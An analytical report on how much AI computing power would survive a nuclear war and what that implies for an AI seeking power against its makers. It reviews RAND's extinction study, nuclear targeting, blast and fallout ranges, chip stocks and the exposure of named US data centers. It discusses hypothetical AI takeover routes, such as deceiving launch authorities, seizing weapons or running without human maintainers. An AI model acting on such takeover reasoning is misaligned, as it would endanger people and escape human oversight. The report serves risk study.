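# Computing power left outside the target zones after a nuclear war

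## The question and the terms of the estimate

A large nuclear war would destroy many of the world's computers and leave others intact. How many would survive, and what they could still do, matters to AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers in the field worry about an AI that seeks power against its makers' wishes. A nuclear war might help such an AI by crippling the governments and armies that could otherwise stop it, but it might also ruin the AI by destroying the computers it needs to run. An AI that planned ahead would have little to gain from a war that destroyed nearly every machine able to run it. If plenty of machines survived, that reason for restraint would be much weaker.

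Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, made the general form of this argument. Winning a conflict takes more than making the other side lose, since both sides can lose. Data centers run on electricity from a grid that people operate and repair, and their chips come from one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. An AI that killed everyone in a world like today's would probably doom itself too. Heninger limits the argument to an AI with long-term goals, which has a reason to care whether it survives, and grants that some human killers choose to die with their victims. The argument also concerns the death of every human, whereas a nuclear war would spare some people and machines, which could change the answer.

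### The RAND study

In May 2025 RAND, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published a report called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate.

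*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer's article in Scientific American, argues that some people would probably survive and could rebuild the species even if an AI launched all of the 12,000-plus nuclear warheads that nine countries hold. People are too numerous and live too far apart for the explosions to reach them all. Detonations over the most fuel-rich places on Earth would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

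The RAND team looked at three ways an AI might cause a nuclear war: a government could give it a part in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who hold launch authority, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". The team did allow that nuclear weapons could add to the harm from a pathogen, which might not have to kill more than 99 percent of people if missiles then struck the remaining population centers.

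For the question of surviving computers, the more important part of the study is its list of what an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would need to have that aim, control key physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and "survive and operate without human maintainers". Vermeer's reason for the last condition is that some people would survive the collapse of society, so the AI would have to keep acting after its human support had gone. The RAND authors judged, in discussing pathogens, that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. But their subject was human survival, and although they stated working infrastructure as a condition, they did not estimate how much of it a nuclear war would leave.

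*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that extinction is the wrong test because conquerors seldom kill everyone. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and the other nine million or so surrendered. An AI could likewise take control first and decide humanity's fate later.

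That is a fair objection to a study of extinction alone, and it matters here because an AI seeking control would leave people alive, some of whom might run its machines under threat or for pay. But the Rotterdam comparison is incomplete, because the army that bombed the city drew its fuel, ammunition and replacements from a home country that the raid did not touch. Today's AI systems depend on the same grids, factories and technicians as the people they would be trying to subdue, and a nuclear war would damage that shared base.

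No published study estimates how much computing power a nuclear war would leave, but several papers discuss attacks on data centers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers whether China or the United States would attack the other's data centers. It describes a deliberate war as hard to imagine, but suggests that either country might risk one, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats data centers that train and run military AI as plausible targets, and cites the lists of airfields and missile silos that cold-war planners kept. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends building large data centers in remote areas, so that an attack on one would spare the cities. A remote data center would also escape an attack on cities, but a planner who saw it as a military asset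 might assign a warhead to it.

### Chips, servers and models

An AI chip is a processor specialized for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic in modern AI. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network, and an AI server holds several AI chips along with ordinary processors and memory. An AI data center is a building or group of neighboring buildings, under one owner or operator, that runs AI chips.

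*What you need to know about AI chips*, from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the power draw of a single chip at around 1,000 watts, about the same as a microwave oven running continuously. A whole site typically needs roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so ten thousand chips need about 20 megawatts, far more than an ordinary office generator can supply.

A model consists mainly of weights, the numbers it learned in training. No hardware can run the model without a copy of the file that contains them. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models, while others keep the weights on machines they control. Training is the long computation that produces or improves a model. Inference means running a finished model, with chips combining a question with the weights to produce an answer. Training is a much larger job, and the most advanced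 projects use tens to hundreds of thousands of chips.

AI chips differ widely in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of their total computing power. The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. These operations use short, low-precision numbers and are now common in both training and inference. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

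By this measure, chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million of these were running, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to operation. The figure goes out of date quickly because the computing power sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

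The H100e measures only theoretical peak arithmetic speed. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the speed and cost of inference, which also depend on how fast chips can read their memory, how much data they can pass to one another and how long each exchange takes. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6 times. The H100e figure could therefore understate how much inference a surviving hall of new, well-connected servers can do, and greatly overstate it for a collection of older chips on slow links.

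### The formula

The estimate multiplies a stock of machines by a series of shares, place by place, and adds up the results:

Usable compute at time t = [sum over places of (stock × share outside target zones × share undamaged × share usable)] × share not yet worn out at time t

- Stock is the computing power in a place on the day the war begins, in H100e. Epoch AI's sales estimates mostly carry an error of about 1.5 times in either direction. They do not subtract retired chips, which probably matters little because most of the stock is recent.
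- A target zone is the area around a likely target where blast, fire or heavy fallout would destroy machines or keep people away from them. The share outside these zones depends heavily on the size of the war, which could stop at nuclear forces or extend to cities and industry.
- Some machines outside the zones would still break, for example through an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can damage electronics and power grids far away. Machines that escape both the target zones and this kind of damage make up the surviving compute.
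- A surviving machine is usable if it also has power, cooling, software, the connections its work requires and someone to operate it.
- The share not yet worn out starts at 100 percent and falls as parts fail.

The formula has no term for new chips because production near the present scale would be unlikely to resume soon after a large nuclear war. Nearly all leading AI chips come from TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan. They also depend on memory from three firms and lithography machines from a single Dutch company.

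Each share applies only to the computing power that remains after the previous factor. A data center that burned down in a city is already excluded, so the loss of its power supply must not reduce the total again.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Northland has nuclear weapons and most of the world's AI chips. Southland is neutral, and nobody attacks it.

| | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
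| Stock (H100e) | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Share outside target zones | 40% | 100% |
| Share undamaged | 80% | 80% |
| Surviving compute (H100e) | 320,000 | 80,000 |
| Share usable | 25% | 50% |
| Usable compute at the start (H100e) | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Together the two countries have 400,000 H100e of surviving compute, but only 120,000 of it is usable. If 20 percent of the working machines fail each year and none are repaired, about 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) will still work after three years. That leaves about 61,000 H100e, less than 6 percent of the original 1.1 million.

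The calculation has to be done separately for each place because Southland had 9 percent of the chips before the war but has a third of the usable ones after it. Applying simple averages of the two countries' shares (70 percent outside target zones, 80 percent undamaged, 37.5 percent usable) to the whole stock would give 231,000 H100e at the start. That is nearly double the right answer, because Southland, the safer country, holds so few of the chips.

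Multiplication also compounds errors. Suppose each of the four shares could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If all four erred in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of sixteen. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and a factor of four would be more typical. Real errors would fall somewhere between, because a bigger war than expected would lower several shares at once by creating more target zones, doing more damage beyond them, and leaving fewer power stations working. The answer therefore has to be a wide range.

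Usable compute is also an upper limit on the compute an AI could control. It includes every machine that somebody could run, but the people in charge of a surviving data center might switch it off or keep it for their own needs.

### Three tasks for the surviving machines

The computing power needed depends on what the AI would have to do. Running an existing model requires the least. It takes a copy of the weights and a group of chips with enough combined memory, and separate groups can run separate copies with little communication between them.

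Training a better model is far more demanding than running an existing one, because large numbers of chips have to work on one computation for weeks and constantly exchange data. The 61,000 H100e in the example might support a serious training run if they were all in one data center that still had power. If they were scattered over a hundred sites in two countries, they might still run many copies of an old model but be close to useless for training a new one.

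More chips would not be enough to keep an AI system running for years. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, wrote in the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence* in January 2026 that AI systems without people would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace their power supply, buildings and chips just to avoid powering down. To multiply, they would also have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build power stations. Cotra calls AI systems that could do all this without people "self-sufficient" and expects them soon. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, thinks they may never come. Cotra also considers it plausible that AI systems could take control of the world while people still did key physical work for them.

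An AI that could run after the war but could not maintain its hardware, or get people to do so, would have limited time before its hardware failed. At the example's failure rate, the 120,000 H100e usable at the start would shrink to about 13,000 in ten years.

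## Which places count as target zones

The number of computers destroyed in a nuclear war would depend mostly on what the two sides chose to hit. Target lists are secret, but official papers and statements since the Cold War show roughly what kinds of places are on them. *Planning for the Unthinkable* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) collects this evidence for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organization that tracks nuclear arsenals. It lists four classes of target in American plans: nuclear forces; leadership, including command posts and key communications; other military forces; and war-supporting industry, from munitions factories to oil refineries and power plants. The list comes from a 1991 report by government auditors, and the FAS team thinks it still broadly holds.

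The evidence on Russia is thinner. The FAS team cites a 2021 briefing by Kristin Ven Bruusgaard, a specialist in Russian strategy. Her list of possible targets starts with warships that threaten Russia's ability to retaliate and with command, early-warning and weapons sites on land, continues with the infrastructure, industry and political centers that keep a state working, and ends with cities. The American list does not include cities, and US policy is not to target civilians as such. But according to American guidance from 1974, attacks on the permitted targets might still do "substantial damage to residential structures and populations".

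### Three sizes of war

*The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001) is the most detailed public reconstruction of a nuclear war plan. The researchers built a database of almost 7,000 possible targets in Russia and simulated attacks on them for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. They understood the real plan to give the president four main options, each including the previous one. The smallest covered nuclear forces and their command, and spared political leaders and, as far as possible, cities. The second added conventional forces and secondary airfields, the third added leadership, and the fourth added economic targets, chiefly weapons assembly and energy.

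The three scenarios follow the same order, but the second and third options are merged and cities are added to the last. In each, the United States and Russia strike the same classes of target in each other's territory.

| Scenario | What each side strikes | Warheads on each country | US deaths in 1970s studies, without evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-forces war | Missile silos, submarine and bomber bases, warhead stores, nuclear command | 500–1,300 | Under 1% to 11% |
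| All-military war | The above, plus conventional forces, other airfields and national leadership | 1,000–2,000 | 14–27% |
| Cities-and-industry war | The above, plus war industry, energy and cities | 1,500–2,600 | 35–77%, or 60–88% if the attacker also aims at people |

The warhead ranges are assumptions fitted to published figures. McKinzie and colleagues assigned 1,289 warheads to Russia's nuclear forces, including 720 to missile silos. The United States has 450 silos, and each takes one or two warheads to destroy, according to Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University in Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack*. A Russian attack on American nuclear forces could therefore use as few as about 500 warheads.

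No public study gives a count of targets for the all-military war. According to McKinzie and colleagues, the whole American target list of 2001 held some 2,000 sites in Russia, including economic ones, so 2,000 is a generous upper estimate. The size of the arsenal limits the largest war. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports an estimate by the head of US Strategic Command that Russia has around 2,600 strategic warheads, including those in reserve. Russia would probably lose some before launch and hold others back.

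The death rates come from the US Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), which summarized government studies of a Soviet first strike. The analysts advised readers to compare the attacks rather than rely on the absolute numbers. Some of the studies assumed three-megaton warheads, so the percentages do not apply to a war today, though the ranking of the attacks by death rate probably does. Deaths rise steeply when the attacks include economic targets, because factories and refineries are in populated areas, as are many computers.

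Even the all-military war would hit cities. The 1979 summary counts state capitals among the "other military targets", with 95 percent of them damaged. The smallest war would avoid cities only if the attacker held back. McKinzie and colleagues found 175 command and communications sites in Russia that an attack on nuclear forces might include, and 78 of them had more than 10,000 people living within five kilometers. According to a National Academy of Sciences study quoted in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, today's warheads are generally more accurate and have lower yields, but some military targets are probably in or near urban areas.

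Counting US allies adds more target zones. Kristensen and colleagues report that Russia has treated all US allies as legitimate targets since 1993, and that allies with their own nuclear weapons or American ones on their soil are likelier targets. Russia has many shorter-range weapons for such attacks. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) put its whole arsenal at about 4,400 warheads, well above the strategic total. Britain and France could also escalate a limited war toward the largest scenario. British planning has long focused on being able to destroy Moscow, and France threatens an enemy's political, economic and military centers.

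A war with China would involve fewer warheads, but a larger share of them might fall on cities. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production. Most are in storage in peacetime. Kristensen (2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that perhaps 34 were on missiles in January 2026. For decades China planned only to retaliate against an enemy's cities. Its larger and more accurate force could now also attack military sites, and the FAS team cannot tell whether the plans have changed. The American target list of 2001 included 300 to 400 Chinese sites. China has since built hundreds of new silos, so the number is probably much higher now.

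Better figures may come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Targeting Project* (2026), a joint effort with the NRDC that updates the 2001 study. It aims to estimate how many targets of each type the United States might threaten in Russia and China, what arsenal that would take and how much fallout would result. When the two groups announced the project on April 29, 2026, its first publication was only a placeholder, and no results seem to have appeared since. Because the project covers American strikes, it may reveal little about an attack on the United States, which matters most for AI chips. American plans may also change. *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China* (Aris, August 2026) reports a classified review that considers shorter-range weapons for regional wars.

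### How far the blast reaches

The energy of a nuclear explosion, its yield, is usually stated in kilotons (kt), each equal to a thousand tons of TNT. The blast spreads through a volume of air, and volume grows with the cube of the radius. An attacker who wants the same pressure at twice the distance therefore needs eight times the yield:

Blast radius = reference radius × (yield ÷ reference yield)^(1/3)

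The area a blast destroys grows with the two-thirds power of the warhead's yield. McKinzie and colleagues calculate, for example, that a 1,000 kt warhead destroys only about 4.6 times the area that a 100 kt warhead does. Ten 100 kt warheads would therefore destroy more than twice the area of one 1,000 kt warhead.

Wood-framed houses collapse at a pressure of roughly 5 pounds per square inch above normal. McKinzie and colleagues calculated how far from an explosion in the air different buildings would suffer severe damage:

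| Building | 300 kt | 475 kt |
|---|---|---|
| Wood-framed house | 4.7 km (69 km²) | 5.4 km (93 km²) |
| Masonry, one or two stories | 3.8 km (47 km²) | 4.5 km (64 km²) |
| Light reinforced concrete, one story | 3.6 km (40 km²) | 4.3 km (58 km²) |
| Reinforced-concrete frame, two to ten stories | 1.7 km (9 km²) | 2.1 km (14 km²) |

The cube-root rule gives a house radius of 5.5 km for the larger warhead, close to the 5.4 km in the table. A data center is usually sturdier than a house, so its walls might survive a blast that flattens houses. But transformers, generators and cooling units often sit outdoors or on the roof, and the same blast would probably wreck many of them. The house radius is therefore a sensible, slightly cautious edge for the blast part of a target zone.

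New START, the arms treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side to deploy 1,550 warheads. An attack with 1,500 warheads of 300 kt would cover 105,000 km² if each blast zone covered 70 km² and none overlapped. That is a little over 1 percent of the land area of the United States, which is about 9.1 million km². With 800 kt warheads, the yield Philippe assumes for an attack on American silos, the figure is about 2 percent. The true area would be smaller in either case, because an attacker would aim two warheads at many silos and some warheads would fail.

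Neither AI chips nor warheads would be spread randomly across the country. If the chips were, the blasts from a full-scale attack would destroy about one in a hundred. Aiming two warheads at each American missile silo would use 900 of the 1,500 warheads on thinly populated areas. In 1978 the US Air Force's chief of staff called the silos "a great sponge" that would absorb Soviet weapons.

Attacks on cities, by contrast, can threaten many people while covering little land. McKinzie and colleagues calculated that 124 warheads of 475 kt could threaten a quarter of the American population as of 1999. The circles they drew around the explosions, each nine kilometers in radius, cover about a third of 1 percent of the country's land in total. Those warheads would affect the survival of computers in cities far more than the 900 aimed at silos. The share of land destroyed is therefore almost useless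 for estimating the share of chips destroyed, which depends on how many chips are within a few kilometers of each class of target.

### Fire and fallout

The nine-kilometer circle marks the area that would burn. The heat of a nuclear explosion starts many separate fires, which can merge into one in a built-up area. McKinzie and colleagues took the radius from a model of such mass fires by the physicist Theodore Postol. The circle covers about 254 km², nearly three times the area in which the blast from the same warhead would flatten houses.

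Mass fire is less certain than blast, and the choice of model makes a large difference. For an attack on Russian cities with 192 warheads, the study's blast model gives 35 million deaths and its fire model gives 54 million. Fire also needs fuel, so a data center among houses and offices would face more danger than one surrounded by fields and parking lots. Even if 1,500 warheads of 475 kt each started a full-size fire, about 4 percent of US land would burn. In cities, though, a site six or eight kilometers from a target might escape the blast and still burn.

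Fallout can cover far more ground than blast. When a warhead explodes near the surface, its fireball sucks up soil, which mixes with the radioactive remains of the bomb and falls downwind. McKinzie and colleagues found that the attack they modeled on Russia's nuclear forces would create lethal conditions over more than 775,000 km², seven times the blast area in the 1,500-warhead example.

The amount of fallout depends on how high the warheads explode. Destroying silos and buried bunkers requires explosions near the ground, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Reactions to Minimal Deterrence Study* explains that an attacker can destroy factories and other soft targets from high enough to avoid large amounts of fallout. Most of the fallout would therefore probably come with the smallest of the three wars, and extending the attack to cities and industry would add mainly blast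 and fire. However, by McKinzie and colleagues' figures, a ground burst wrecks the strongest steel and concrete buildings over a wider area than an air burst does, so an attacker set on destroying a modern city center might accept the fallout.

Where the fallout lands depends on the weather. Philippe's team simulated an 800 kt explosion at each of the 450 American silos, using the recorded winds for every day of 2021. Deaths ranged from 340,000 with the winds of July 1 to 4.6 million with those of December 2, and averaged 1.4 million. A dose of about 4 gray (Gy), the standard unit of absorbed radiation, kills half the people who receive it. In Montana, North and South Dakota, Nebraska and Minnesota, most residents faced an average outdoor dose above 1 Gy over four days, enough to kill some of them. Most people in North America, however, live where the chance of such a dose is about 1 percent.

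Fallout from the missile fields is a small risk for a data center far from the silos but a large one for a data center on the northern plains. The simulation covers only the silos, so it leaves out the fallout that ground bursts on command bunkers and runways would add elsewhere.

Fallout does little direct harm to computers. Ordinary chips generally tolerate a total dose of tens to hundreds of gray, far more than a person can survive, and the roof and walls of a data center keep out much of the radiation. The machines might be undamaged, but nobody could safely go in to restart a generator or replace a failed pump. A large building would give staff already inside some protection, but they would have to stay there for days with whatever food and water they had.

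A common rule of thumb is that radiation from fallout drops to a tenth whenever the time since the explosion grows sevenfold. If fallout gives off 10 Gy per hour one hour after the explosion, enough to kill within the hour, the rate is about 0.1 Gy per hour after two days and about 0.01 after two weeks. A technician could then make a short visit, though a full working week outdoors would still bring a dose of 0.4 Gy. After fourteen weeks the rate is 0.001 Gy per hour, so each hour outside delivers as much as the yearly limit for the general public. Washing down the site and working mostly indoors would reduce the dose.

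The part of a target zone that comes from fallout shrinks over weeks and months, unlike the part that comes from blast and fire. The estimate excludes machines that are under heavy fallout at the start. This makes the figure for the first days somewhat low, because a data center with power might keep running for a while after its staff had fled. Some of the excluded machines could also come back into use later, if they had not deteriorated in the meantime.

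### Data centers as deliberate targets

The target zones described so far include a data center only if it is near a base, a command post or a factory on the list. An attacker could also target the data center itself, so the estimate covers each scenario with and without such attacks, which gives six cases in all.

With the switch on, data centers fit into existing classes of target. An attacker might target those that support nuclear command in a nuclear-forces war, those that run other military systems in an all-military war, and any large one, as part of the economy, in a cities-and-industry war. The nearest precedent in the published studies is McKinzie and colleagues' decision to include all 44 Russian satellite ground stations, even civilian ones, among the command targets. They did so because military and commercial equipment probably shared the same sites and because Russia would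 probably fall back on civilian links in a crisis. The same reasoning would cover a commercial data center that also ran military software.

The switch hardly affects the area destroyed but could greatly affect the number of chips that survive. Suppose that half of a country's AI chips were in 20 large data centers, each several kilometers from any other target. All 20 would survive the blast with the switch off. Turning it on would add 20 warheads of 300 kt, which would destroy the data centers and cover 1,400 km², less than 0.02 percent of US land. The strikes could also be non-nuclear, like Iran's strikes on data centers in 2026.

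Once the largest sites are hit, each further strike would destroy less. McKinzie and colleagues reprint a calculation from the 1960s by Robert McNamara, then US defense secretary, of what one-megaton warheads would do to Soviet industry. The first 100 would destroy half of its capacity and 400 would destroy 74 percent, but 1,600 would destroy only 80 percent. Computing power may follow a similar curve, in which case even a determined attack on data centers would leave many small ones standing.

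## AI data centers in nuclear-armed states and their allies

How quickly that curve flattens for AI depends on how many chips exist, which countries hold them and how many are at each site. Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates of all three. About 90% of the world's AI computing power is in countries that have nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's, so most of the AI computing power a nuclear war could destroy is there.

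### The world stock in December 2026

Any total goes out of date within months. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave more than 15 million H100e, and in May its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gave about 20 million. The difference probably reflects one more quarter of sales.

The first of two calculations to update the figure starts from sales. At the recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year, the 16 million H100e that chip makers had sold by September 2025 would have grown to about 42 million by September 2026. If installation takes three months, roughly that amount is running now.

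The other method starts from the data centers themselves. In late November 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centers whose computing hardware could draw a total of 15.7 gigawatts. The five largest hold about 1,100 H100e per megawatt. If the average for all 99 is nearer 1,000, because some use older or less efficient chips, together they hold about 16 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the tracked sites made up 46 percent of the world's working AI computing power on December 3, which implies a world total of about 34 million H100e. The 90 percent confidence interval for that share runs from 30 to 79 percent, so this method alone gives a range of 20 to 52 million.

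The two results are close, so this report uses an estimate of 40 million H100e, with a plausible range of 25 to 55 million. If the war began a year later, there would be about 100 million at the current rate. Quarterly sales are still growing very fast, though more slowly than in 2023, when they rose roughly sixfold. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of the TPUs it supplies to Google in the third quarter of 2026, equal to a tenth of what the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

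Because the stock grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, about three-fifths of it is less than a year old. Where companies are building now therefore matters more than where data centers have traditionally been.

### Shares by country

The United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself. These figures come from an analysis of customs records that Epoch AI released in October 2026 and describes in *Geopolitics of AI*.

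Customs records can show where AI chips end up because so few countries make them. Most leading AI chips come from Taiwan, and factories in several countries build them into servers. A chip that ends up anywhere else has to cross a border, where officials record the kind of goods, their value and the trading partner. In outline, the value of the hardware that stayed in a country is its imports plus its domestic production, minus its exports. Computing power can then be estimated from that value using prices and chip specifications.

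The customs analysis is imprecise because customs categories do not cleanly separate AI servers from ordinary ones and because smugglers falsify their declarations. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 was about 3 percent of the world stock at the time and perhaps a third of China's. If the customs analysis misses much of this, China's share could be a few percentage points higher than 10 percent.

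An older count that used a different method gave similar results. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) draws on a list of about 500 large AI systems compiled from company announcements, rankings and web searches. The United States had about 75 percent of the listed computing power and China 15 percent, while Britain, Germany and Japan had only marginal shares. The list covered just 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity in early 2025, so its agreement with the customs figures supports them mainly for the United States.

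That leaves 18 percent for everyone else. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes about 5 percent for Europe. A combined 4 percent is a reasonable assumption for Japan, South Korea, India and northern allies such as Canada, though nobody seems to have published a firm figure. Russia probably has well under 1 percent, so American strikes on Russia would hardly affect the total. Nuclear-armed states and their allies would then hold about 91 percent of the stock, or 36 million H100e, including 29 million in the United States.

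### The largest American sites

Five campuses hold about 4.85 million H100e, an eighth of the world's AI computing power. The largest is Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee. The others are an Oracle site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas; an Amazon site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana; Meta's Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio; and Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta.

Epoch AI estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. When the number of chips is undisclosed, its researchers count the cooling units, estimate how much heat these can remove and infer how much power the computers inside draw. They expect the power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The ranking changes quickly. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put New Carlisle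 first and Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, second. By the end of the month, the estimate for Colossus 2 had risen to 1,246 megawatts, which put it first.

The table compares these five sites and several others with the likely targets in each of the three wars. Sizes for the five largest are from late November, and the rest are from a list Epoch AI drew up in June. Distances are approximate and measured in a straight line. "Clear" means that no likely target is near enough for blast, fire or heavy local fallout to be a serious danger. "At risk" means that fire or fallout could reach the site, or that a nearby plant or airfield might be on the target list. "Probably lost" means that a very likely target is within about nine kilometers, the radius of a mass fire from a 475 kt warhead.

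| Site | H100e | Nearby targets | Nuclear-forces war | All-military war | Cities-and-industry war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,475,000 | Airport with a military transport wing, 7 km; refinery; large city | Clear | At risk | Probably lost |
| Stargate, Abilene | 1,019,000 | Dyess Air Force Base, 10 km | At risk | At risk | At risk |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | Power station and steel works close by | Clear | Clear | At risk |
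| Prometheus, New Albany | 770,000 | Central Columbus, 25 km | Clear | Clear | At risk |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | Atlanta airport, 20 km | Clear | Clear | At risk |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 450,000 | Racine, 10 km; Milwaukee, 35 km | Clear | Clear | At risk |
| Three Google sites around Omaha | 380,000 | US Strategic Command, 10–30 km | At risk | At risk | At risk |
| Google Pryor, Oklahoma | 310,000 | Power station close by | Clear | Clear | At risk |
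| Microsoft Goodyear, Arizona | 210,000 | Luke Air Force Base, 12 km | Clear | At risk | At risk |
| Meta Rosemount, Minnesota | 200,000 | Oil refinery, 5 km | Clear | Clear | Probably lost |

These sites hold 6.4 million H100e, or a little over a fifth of the American total. A nuclear-forces war would put 22 percent of that computing power at risk, and an all-military war would put 48 percent at risk, mostly because of Memphis. In a cities-and-industry war, no site on the list would be clear, and about a quarter of the computing power would probably be lost. The list includes the Omaha sites and Goodyear because they are close to bases, so it probably overstates the danger the two smaller wars pose to American data centers in general.

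### Remote does not mean safe

Abilene, which has about 130,000 people and is some 275 km from Dallas, is at risk in a nuclear war mainly because of Dyess, one of the Air Force's few bomber bases. The Air Force converted the B-1Bs based there to carry only conventional weapons, so an attack limited strictly to nuclear forces might spare the base. But nuclear-armed aircraft could use its long runway in a crisis, and the Air Force plans to station the new nuclear-capable B-21 there. A broader attack on military targets would almost certainly include Dyess.

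The data center would probably survive the blast. By the cube-root rule, even an 800 kt warhead would flatten houses only out to about 6.5 km, and the campus is roughly 10 km northeast of the runway. Fire might not reach it either, since much of the land between is open and dry, with little to burn. Fallout is the greater danger. An attacker trying to crater the runway would set off the warhead near the ground, and winds from the west or southwest could carry the fallout toward the campus. The attacker might also spread several warheads around the base to catch bombers just after takeoff, and one of those could explode much closer to the campus.

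That one base could affect a large part of the world's AI computing power. All eight buildings on the campus are probably running now, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Microsoft is expanding next door and may have 1.5 million H100e there by late 2027. Just across the county line, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects another 4.2 million H100e by the end of 2028. If the builders keep to these plans, almost 7 million H100e will be within a short drive of the base, more than the country's five largest campuses hold today.

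Data centers around Omaha would be in danger even in the smallest nuclear war, because US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, has its headquarters at Offutt Air Force Base on the city's southern edge. The base would be among the first targets in any attack on nuclear command. Part of the command center is underground, so an attacker would probably use ground bursts and more than one warhead. Google has data centers in Council Bluffs, 10 to 15 km northeast of the base, in Papillion, 15 to 20 km west of it, and in northwest Omaha, about 30 km away.

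All three sites are outside the blast radius of the warheads considered so far. The fallout would probably drift mostly eastward, toward Council Bluffs, which has the most computing power of the three at 160,000 H100e. The sites in Papillion and northwest Omaha would have a better chance of avoiding it, but they could also receive fallout from the missile fields farther west. Nebraska is one of the states where most residents received a dangerous outdoor dose in Philippe's simulation. It has four of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, and neighboring Iowa has four more.

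A site on the edge of a city can be safer than any of these. The Fairwater campus near Atlanta is about 20 km from the airport and farther from downtown. Neither of the smaller wars would give an attacker an obvious reason to hit anything close enough to damage it. A site's safety depends on its distance from the nearest target, and nearby population is a poor guide to that distance unless the attacker is aiming at cities.

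### Counting buildings and counting chips

The best-known study of data center locations at first seems to suggest that much less computing power would lie outside the target zones. Camilla Ancona and colleagues at New York University mapped 4,283 data centers in the contiguous United States for a 2026 paper in Nature Cities. *Inside the Urban Machine*, NYU Tandon's summary of the study, reports that 97.5 percent were in metropolitan or micropolitan areas. The rest were on average only 8.5 miles (about 14 km) from the nearest urban edge. Local generating capacity was the strongest predictor of data center locations. Data centers also clustered near IT workers, fast internet connections and the grid links of closed coal plants.

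The figures do not support the university summary's conclusion that the cloud "lives downtown", because a metropolitan area can include land far from any downtown. In American statistics, it consists of the whole county around a city of at least 50,000 people, plus any neighboring counties with many commuters. A micropolitan area is defined the same way around a smaller town. The Phoenix metropolitan area covers two counties and about 38,000 km², more than Belgium, while a 300 kt warhead flattens houses over about 70 km². All five of the largest AI campuses are in metropolitan areas, including the one in Abilene and the one among the fields of northern Indiana.

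The study also gives every building the same weight, whether it holds a few racks of office servers or a million H100e. Most of the 4,283 facilities probably contain few AI chips or none. If the American stock is 29 million H100e, the five largest campuses contain 17 percent of it but would make up only about 0.1 percent of the study's buildings. The Washington region has 610 facilities, 14 percent of the national total and far more than anywhere else, but Epoch AI's list of large AI sites includes only seven in all of Virginia, compared with 15 in Texas.

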